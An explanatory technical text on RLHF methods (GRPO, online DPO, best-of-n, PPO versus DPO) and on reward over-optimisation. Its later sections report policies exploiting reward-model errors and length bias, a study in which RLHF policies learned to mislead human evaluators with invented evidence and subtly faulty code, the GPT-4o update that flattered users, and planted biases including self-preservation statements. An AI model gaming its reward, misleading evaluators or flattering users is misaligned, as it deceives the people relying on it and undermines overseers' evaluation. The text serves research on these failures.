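How the loss is averaged over tokens can affect the length of the policy's answers. The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length, so each token has a weight of 0.20 in a 5-token answer and 0.10 in a 10-token answer. This can bias the policy against long answers. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch gives every token the same weight, but long answers then contribute more to the update, which can encourage wordiness.

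DPO learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, so it needs no advantages. In online DPO, a reward model supplies new pairs throughout training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and prompts that users had typed into ChatGPT. For each prompt, the current policy generated several answers, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the new pair. The DPO loss then made the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, with both measured against the reference policy.

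Online DPO and GRPO gave similar results. GRPO scored 54.3 and online DPO 50.4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, but online DPO did better on the other three measures. Online DPO also needs less memory for the update, which uses only two answers per prompt.

The answers can come from a slightly older copy of the policy. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a semi-online version, which refreshes the copy that writes the answers only every 5 or 10 updates. It did about as well as the fully online version, and it lets answer-writing run in parallel with training. Refreshing the copy every 100 updates made training on these prompts unstable.

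### Best-of-n: selection without training

Best-of-n can replace policy training as well as test reward models. The program samples n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. In the three-answer example with n = 4, it returns A only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.5⁴, or 0.06. It returns B with probability 0.35 and C with probability 0.59. Only the order of the scores matters, so raising C's reward from 2 to 200 would not change these probabilities, whereas under the KL-regularised objective it would give C practically all the probability.

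Best-of-n also moves the distribution of answers away from the reference policy, by at most:

KL(best-of-n, reference) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural). Many papers used the formula as the exact divergence until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In the three-answer example with n = 4, the bound is 0.64 and the true value is 0.56. With only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that the same one rarely turns up twice, as with summaries of several dozen tokens.

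If the reward model's scores decide the winner, best-of-n beats a single fresh answer from the reference policy with probability at most n/(n + 1). With n = 16, there are 17 answers, each equally likely to score highest, so the fresh answer wins one time in 17 and the limit is 94 per cent. A human or GPT-4 judge would usually find a smaller advantage, because the reward model makes mistakes.

According to Beirami and colleagues, several studies have found that best-of-n gives a better win rate than reinforcement learning at the same divergence. However, the system must generate n samples for every answer it gives a user, which makes large divergences impractical. The formula implies that a divergence of 14, where the 6.7-billion-parameter TL;DR policy ended, would take at least 3.3 million samples per post.

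Developers can avoid the repeated computation by fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring answers. One such method, RAFT, trains only on the best answer in each group. In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, RAFT reached a win rate of 73.2 per cent on TL;DR with four answers per prompt, about five points below RLOO, which also learns from the lower-scoring answers.

### TL;DR from start to finish

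Stiennon and colleagues ran the full procedure with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. In each run, the policy, the reward model and the value model were the same size. The researchers gave the value model its own parameters instead of attaching it to the policy, because early updates to a shared network could damage what the policy had already learned. They started the value model from the reward model's weights. Reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days.

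Labelers preferred the larger policy's summaries to the posters' own about 65 per cent of the time after a correction for length. They also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policy's summaries got the top overall rating 45 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 per cent for the posters' summaries. The policy beat the supervised model on all four scales, by the widest margin on coverage. Differences in length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model in the head-to-head comparisons.

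The gains also carried over to news articles. Without any training on news, the policy summarised articles almost as well as a model of similar size that had trained on news summaries, using about half as many tokens. Training on preferences worked, but the researchers could not afford to test what a supervised model could have learned if the labelers had spent their time writing good summaries instead of comparing them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that comparing summaries was the best use of the labelers' time.

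Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2024 with Pythia, a family of openly available models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with four random seeds to separate real effects from luck, and used one learning rate for all three kinds of training. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries in pairs, presented in random order. Larger reward models were more accurate on held-out pairs, at 63, 67 and 69 per cent, and larger policies generally won more often. The best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the posters' summaries nearly 80 per cent of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 2020 results, which came from human judges. Longer summaries tended to win more often, but the PPO policies beat the supervised models at every length.

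Two of the four runs with the smallest model failed, producing summaries that ran words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred those summaries to the posters' own less than 20 per cent of the time. The two runs' divergence from the reference policy reached about 50 and 85, yet both scored higher than the other runs on the training objective, which is the reward after the penalty for divergence.

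The researchers used β = 0.05, so a divergence of 85 reduced the reward by 4.25 points, and the reward model scored the garbled text highly enough to outweigh that penalty. At this β, the formula for the best policy multiplies a summary's probability relative to another's by about 485 million for each extra point of reward. A penalty this small does little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. The smallest reward model also made more errors, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 and 77 per cent for the larger ones.

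### Details that break a run

A model ends its answer by outputting an end-of-text token. Stage one trains the reward model's output only at that token. At other positions its outputs are meaningless and almost always negative, so a summary without the token has no valid score. Huang and colleagues always sample 53 tokens and cut the summary at the first end-of-text token. If there is none, they assign a score of −1, so the policy learns to finish within the limit.

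The summaries in a batch have different lengths, so the program fills out the short ones with padding tokens and excludes those tokens from the loss. Many programmers use the end-of-text token as padding. The program then also excludes the token that marks the real end of each summary, so the model never learns to stop, which adds to the tendency of RLHF models to write too much. Using a separate padding token avoids the problem.

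Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, gives the same token a different probability each time the program computes it. This makes the KL penalty unreliable, and PPO's ratio differs from 1 before the policy has changed. A similar mismatch occurs if the policy samples at a temperature of 0.7, which favours its more likely tokens, but the program computes log-probabilities without the same adjustment. In an informal test, Huang and colleagues found that with this mismatch, the divergence rose faster than expected and the results got worse.

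Even the implementation of the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into changes to the network, can affect training. The 2019 code used the TensorFlow library's version of the Adam optimiser. The version in PyTorch, another library, applies a small stabilising constant slightly differently and, with the same nominal settings, made much larger changes early in training. After two passes, clipping affected more than four times as many tokens, and the approximate divergence was six times as large. The effect was stronger in the larger of the two models tested.

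None of these errors stops the program. Several bugs on Lambert's checklist also leave training running, but the policy learns the wrong thing. For example, a program may include the prompt's tokens in the loss, or attach the score to a padding token at the end of the row instead of the last token of the answer.

### Curves to watch

Developers therefore plot several quantities during training. The table follows Lambert's guidance, with short answers added as a second warning sign for length.

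| Curve | Usual course | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Steady rise | Spikes, swings or an early plateau |
| KL divergence | Gradual rise from zero | A sudden jump, or no movement at all |
| Answer length | Stable or slightly rising | Continuous growth, or a collapse to very short answers |
| Entropy | Slow fall | A rapid fall towards zero |
| Share of tokens clipped | 5 to 30 per cent | None, or more than half |

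The shape of a curve is more informative than its level. Lambert describes a divergence of 2 to 5 as healthy and one above 10 as an explosion, but the successful TL;DR policy of 2020 ended at 14. The usual clipping range doesn't always apply either. Ahmadian and colleagues saw clipping rates below 5 per cent in runs that learned normally.

If the divergence stays at zero, the policy is not changing. If it jumps while the reward climbs, the policy may have found text that the reward model scores highly by mistake, as in the two failed runs with the smallest Pythia model. Some programs adjust β automatically to prevent this. The 2019 code had a target divergence of 6 and raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

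Answers that keep getting longer usually point to length bias in the reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues saw this when training on user prompts. They left the reward model unchanged and used a length-adjusted reward to choose which saved version of the policy to keep. On mathematics problems, when they kept the reference policy fixed instead of updating it regularly, answers in some runs instead collapsed to a very short length and the reward on held-out problems fell.

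Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it nears zero, the policy gives nearly the same answer every time, and further sampling teaches it little. In the mathematics runs, entropy fell sharply under every method that generated fresh answers, even though the average length looked normal. Adding a loss term that rewards higher entropy did not reliably fix this. Entropy fell less on the user prompts, possibly because a reward model gives graded scores instead of only right or wrong.

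The curves can look smooth even when the policy is bad, and reading samples regularly is a safeguard that takes little effort. Anyone who had read a few summaries from the failed Pythia runs would have noticed the missing spaces.

### Learned rewards beside checkable ones

Some tasks do not need a reward model, because a program can check the answer. In mathematics, the program can compare the final result with a known solution and give a reward of 1 or 0. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used GRPO at scale on such problems for its 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and also trained the model on tasks without checkable answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many developers have switched off the KL penalty for training with checkable rewards as this kind of training has spread. The case for the penalty is weaker there, because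 a correct checker does not become less reliable when the policy writes in an unfamiliar way.

One training run can use both kinds of reward. The team at Meta put mathematics problems and user prompts in the same batches. A checking program scored the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the rest. They trained with online DPO, pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one for each mathematics problem. They skipped a problem if its sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, since these couldn't form a pair. This happened with about half of the problems in each batch.

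| Training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model | MATH500 (per cent correct) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| User prompts only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |
| User prompts, then mathematics | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then user prompts | 33.3 | 61.2 |

Training on the reward model's scores alone made the policy worse at mathematics than it was at the start. Adding checkable problems prevented this and also improved the Arena-Hard score, possibly because Arena-Hard includes mathematics and programming questions. Training on user prompts last erased the earlier gains in mathematics, while the reverse order preserved most of them. These results all come from one starting model, so the best order may differ for other models. They are still a reason to keep some checkable problems in the training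 data for as long as the policy is training on a learned reward.

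## When the score rises and quality falls

The two failed Pythia runs are an extreme case of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising past some point in training while the true quality of the answers falls. Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The decline is usually harder to see than missing spaces, so developers need other ways to tell when to stop training.

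### A large reward model in place of people

Because human comparisons are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score throughout.

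One prompt was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, the top answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado. The proxy's score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score had fallen from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a description of a pothole, which got a higher gold score than the sponge. The gold model clearly makes mistakes too, but the experiment only needs a fixed target that the proxies copy imperfectly.

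Single prompts jump about like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a reflects how fast the gold score rises, and b reflects how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fits less well very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

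### One curve worked to its peak

This example uses the round numbers a = 1 and b = 0.2 for a best-of-n curve. The gold score is in standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

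The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b), or 2.5. The gold score peaks there at a²/(4b), or 1.25. Drawing 60,000 samples, about 43 times as many as the peak requires, gives worse answers. The first 16 samples provide 79 per cent of the possible gain, so stopping well before the peak loses little.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 6.05, a divergence of about 37, with a gold score of 1.51. In the experiments too, reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so a divergence that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

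Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the gold score and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score, so a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every training pair, the proxy may give a very long answer a high score even though the extra length no longer helps.

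### What more parameters and more labels change

Larger proxies had smaller values of b under both methods. In the best-of-n example, halving b to 0.1 would double both the best distance and the peak gold score. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data did not improve the gold score, while one pass through four times as much data improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

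Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(K, log M)

K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The reasoning treats training as choosing the best answer from a set. M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers, so the labels cannot identify an answer better than the best of those. If quality follows a normal distribution, the quality of the best of many random answers grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

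The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for growth with the square root of M. Growth with log M alone explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for very slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The test included no policy trained by reinforcement learning and no human labels.

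If the formula holds, the permitted divergence should grow in proportion to log M. As M rises from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as many comparisons allow only about twice the divergence. A developer can use this to adjust a limit that already works, but still has to find the first limit by measurement.

### Length as an exploit

Length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (human comparisons of long answers to questions), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions and answers ranked by upvotes), and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (machine-made dialogue preferences).

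When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the WebGPT model at first answered with one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote seven sentences, covering safety concerns and medical conditions and concluding that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

To see how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers compared answers from before and after training whose lengths fell within the same 20-token range. On WebGPT, improvement among answers of similar length accounted for only 2 per cent of the gain in reward. The figure was 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit and so had less room to grow.

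They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. The table gives win rates against the supervised model, with average length in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of 8 samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

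The judge was AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models. With 500 prompts per dataset, the differences between the first two rows are within the margin of error. A bias towards length in the judge can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the length-trained policies beat the longest-of-8 method even though their answers were shorter. Removing the KL penalty from the length-trained runs cut their win rate on RLCD from 64 to 51 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

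The problem starts in the preference data. In WebGPT, the longer answer is the preferred one in 55.7 per cent of pairs, and the learned reward model matches the label in 61.5 per cent. The reward model therefore learned little from those labels beyond what a word count would give.

### Stopping early or raising the penalty

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest remedy, but its effect is mostly the same as stopping training sooner. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy's score at a given divergence without improving the gold score, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty weight. Against the ordinary PPO policies, the new policies won only 43 to 45 per cent of comparisons, while the supervised models, which had no reinforcement learning, won 37 to 42 per cent. On RLCD, the stronger penalty did not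 even shorten the answers.

Early stopping also limits the decline in quality, with less guesswork than choosing a penalty. A developer can save the policy at intervals, have people or an independent judge compare the saved versions on new prompts, and keep the best one. If the penalty only affects where on the curve training ends, saved versions from one run provide the same information as several runs with different penalties.

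### Ensembles

An ensemble uses several reward models and distrusts answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted five reward models to the same comparisons, changing only the random starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Here is an invented example:

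| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| B | 3.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

One reward model badly overrates answer B. The mean still puts B first, while the other two methods put A first.

The researchers used a gold model's scores as the true measure of quality and flipped 25 per cent of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, while the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty weight of 0.01 to remove it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

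Five reward models take more memory and computing than one, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a less demanding way to estimate the uncertainty of a single model. Ensembles also work only where their members' scores differ. If the preference pairs favour long answers, all five reward models will probably learn the same bias.

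### Separating length from quality

Developers can target length directly by calibrating the finished reward model, as in stage one, or by changing the preference data or the reward. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked very well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and won 57 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, which is close to guessing. On RLCD, the reward model still favoured length after balancing, and the policy won only 44 per cent of comparisons. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped the policy from learning on two of the three datasets.

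Controlling length does not always prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also fits GPT-4 win rates for DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Adding a length correction to those methods changed the win rates but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

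### New labels for the reward model

Developers can also refit the reward model to labels on the policy's latest answers, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, and train the policy for another round. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance into k rounds would add b × d × log k to the gold score, if a and b stay constant and the distances add up. With the earlier values of b = 0.25 and d = 6.05, two rounds add 1.05 over a single round, three add 1.66 and four add 2.10, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

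*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that supplied the labels. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and most versions of the method gained little after the third. Fitting each new reward model to the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was also safer, since a policy carried over from an earlier round often failed to recover if it had been over-optimised in that round. In practice, each round would need another batch of human labels.

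### When people are the ones misled

The gold-model experiments treat the labels as correct by definition, but people can be wrong about what they are judging. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained with human feedback that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. New labels do not fix this error if the labelers make the same mistake.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in question answering and programming. In question answering, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In programming, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The reward for question answering came from a model fitted either to general chat preferences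 or to judgments of such arguments. The reward for programming came from checking the program against the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

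Training barely changed the share of correct answers. Evaluators found the trained policy's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

These figures probably overstate the danger of ordinary training. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut each story to under 500 tokens, which left 86 to 88 per cent of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never received the story, so they could reward a plausible argument but not a correct answer. The critics reran the version with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer Llama model, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they restored the cuts, accuracy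 stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut about a third of the prompts. The original result therefore shows what can happen when a reward cannot detect errors, but not how often this happens with a well-built reward model.

A clearer case is the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in late April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It first explained, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account, which says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other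 changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. The model had been trained partly to win users' approval, so these users' approval was not an independent check. OpenAI later said the release was the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements look good.

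### A bias that comes with better answers

Training on preferences can also strengthen a trait that labelers do not want, if that trait tends to appear in the better answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created this situation by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model so that, for prompts containing "can you", its good answers usually mentioned AI and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1 per cent, only the rejected one did. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one that did not mention AI 79 per cent of the time.

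A preference label does not record the reason for a choice, so the reward model learned to favour mentions of AI as well as quality. PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19 to 100 per cent. The win rate also rose, so a developer who looked only at that would have seen a successful run. When the researchers instead planted sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Coca-Cola, or statements about self-preservation, best-of-n strengthened those too. When biased and unbiased answers were equally good, the bias did not grow.

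The usual remedies that reduced the bias also limited the improvement in answers. Refreshing the reward model held the bias down by the fifth round, but the win rate also rose more slowly. Averaging the weights of several reward models produced a win rate above 90 per cent, but the bias was 100 per cent. Two other designs kept the bias to 59 and 67 per cent, but their win rates reached only 64 and 70 per cent. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever creates such a link between quality and bias. The link would not have to affect much of the data, since the bias still grew when only 5 per cent of the preference pairs carried it.

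## Two stages or direct training: what the comparisons found

The two main options for a developer with a supervised fine-tuned model and a set of preference pairs are the two-stage procedure and training the policy directly on the pairs, usually with DPO. DPO is much simpler to run, and in its first tests in 2023 it also gave better results than PPO. In most later comparisons online training did better, by margins ranging from less than one point to more than twenty.

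### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL-regularised objective. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy:

r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

Z is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β × log(π*(A) / π_ref(A)) − β × log(π*(B) / π_ref(B))

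In the earlier three-answer example with β = 1, the best policy gives C 2.65 times its reference probability and B 0.97 times. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.97 and −0.03, and their difference of 1 equals the gap between the rewards of C and B.

Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training in the place of π* and fit it to the labels just as stage one fits a reward model:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × log(policy(preferred) / reference(preferred)) − β × log(policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)))

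Each answer now has an implicit score equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The two policies start out identical, so every score is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. As in stage one, the corrections are strongest for pairs ranked wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

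A small β lets the policy move far from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the policy predicts a label with probability 0.9 only after the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. For two 48-token summaries, that means raising the probability of each token in the preferred summary by about a quarter and lowering the probability of each token in the rejected one by about a fifth.

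DPO keeps only the policy and the reference policy in memory. It fits no reward model or value model and does not sample during training. It also drops PPO's clipping range, λ and number of passes over each batch, leaving β and ordinary settings such as the learning rate to tune.

### The first results

For TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with both DPO and PPO, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the reference summaries. DPO won about 61 per cent of comparisons and PPO 57 per cent, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to the base model's, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26 per cent. Human raters in a smaller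 check also preferred DPO's summaries of the Reddit posts to PPO's.

Another test used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained on the classifier itself. Since both methods have the same optimal policy and this version of PPO used the correct reward, the gap must have come from PPO's optimisation.

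The PPO baselines may have been weak in general. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a ready-made PPO model and could not get it to beat an untuned Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute. On TL;DR, PPO scored about ten points higher in later experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, although they started from a different model. DPO may have had room to improve too, because Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned β.

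### The verdict reverses

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO and DPO on Llama 2 7B, using Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 comparisons of a chat assistant's answers. GPT-4 rated the PPO answer better in 42 per cent of cases and the DPO answer better in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. Counting each tie as half a win, PPO's win rate over DPO was 56 per cent. The two methods were closer when measured against the dataset's preferred answers, with win rates of 67.5 per cent for PPO and 65.5 per cent for DPO.

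The gap was far larger on CodeContest, a set of problems from programming competitions. Code Llama 34B wrote 1,000 programs for each problem and could submit ten of them after a public test. The supervised model solved 15.2 per cent of the problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4 per cent. DPO solved none and wrote many meaningless snippets, while an iterative version solved 3.2 per cent. PPO's reward came from running test cases, so the result supports training on fresh answers with a reliable check but provides little evidence about learned reward models.

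Xu and colleagues explain DPO's failures with a small example. The reference policy gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C, and the only preference pair favours A over B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, regardless of C's probability. A policy that answers C 90 per cent of the time and A 10 per cent therefore fits the data as well as one that always answers A. In PPO, giving C any probability would incur an infinite KL penalty. Real language models give no answer a probability of exactly zero, but the researchers saw a milder form of the effect in an experiment with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though no preference pair included it. A reward model can also overrate such answers, but PPO samples them during training, and the KL penalty then applies.

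This makes DPO sensitive to the source of its preference pairs. Starting from a model trained on unrelated instructions, DPO gave safe answers 55.4 per cent of the time on a safety dataset, and PPO 99.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised DPO's rate to 71.8 per cent. Four rounds of iterative DPO, in which the policy generated new answers and a reward model labelled them, reached 99.9 per cent, but the resulting model's answers were clearly less helpful than PPO's.

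A broader study found a much smaller difference. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on five preference datasets, giving both methods the same labels, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. On the HH data, PPO averaged 57.9 overall and DPO 57.8. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems.

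### Same loss, different answers

PPO and DPO differ in their loss as well as in the source of their answers. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the difference in loss by using IPO for both an online and an offline version. IPO is a relative of DPO that pulls the gap between two implicit scores towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. The researchers trained a preference model on the offline version's pairs and used it to label the online version's fresh answers. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the offline pairs and judged the final answers.

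Online training did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Its lead was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue. Swamy and colleagues also found that online training did better in controlled experiments on TL;DR. The result is puzzling because both versions start from the same labels.

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations. They saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. On most of the datasets, this policy did little better than the earlier offline policy, despite having the same data as the online one. Training on pairs written by the finished online policy, which contained much better answers, did not close the gap. Offline training improved more when at least one answer in each pair came from the supervised model, which is where the policy starts. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies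 grew, up to 11 billion parameters.

The online policies wrote better answers, but they were also worse at classifying pairs. A policy can classify a pair by comparing the implicit scores of the two answers. Offline policies matched 60 to 70 per cent of the labels in the original data, while online policies matched about 50 per cent or fewer. Offline training made the preferred answers less likely over time, but it fitted the labels by making the rejected answers less likely still. The lost probability must have gone to answers outside the dataset, as in the example with answer C. DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to what the policy will write.

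### How fresh the answers need to be

The semi-online runs of Lanchantin and colleagues fall between offline and online training. The table compares them with an offline run, in which the model wrote all the answers before training began. All the runs used the DPO loss, and GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers.

| Copy refreshed | AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | Arena-Hard (score) | MATH500 (% correct) |
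|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Never (offline) | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Every 100 updates | – | – | 58.9 |
| Every 10 updates | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Every 5 updates | 58.5 | 49.8 | – |
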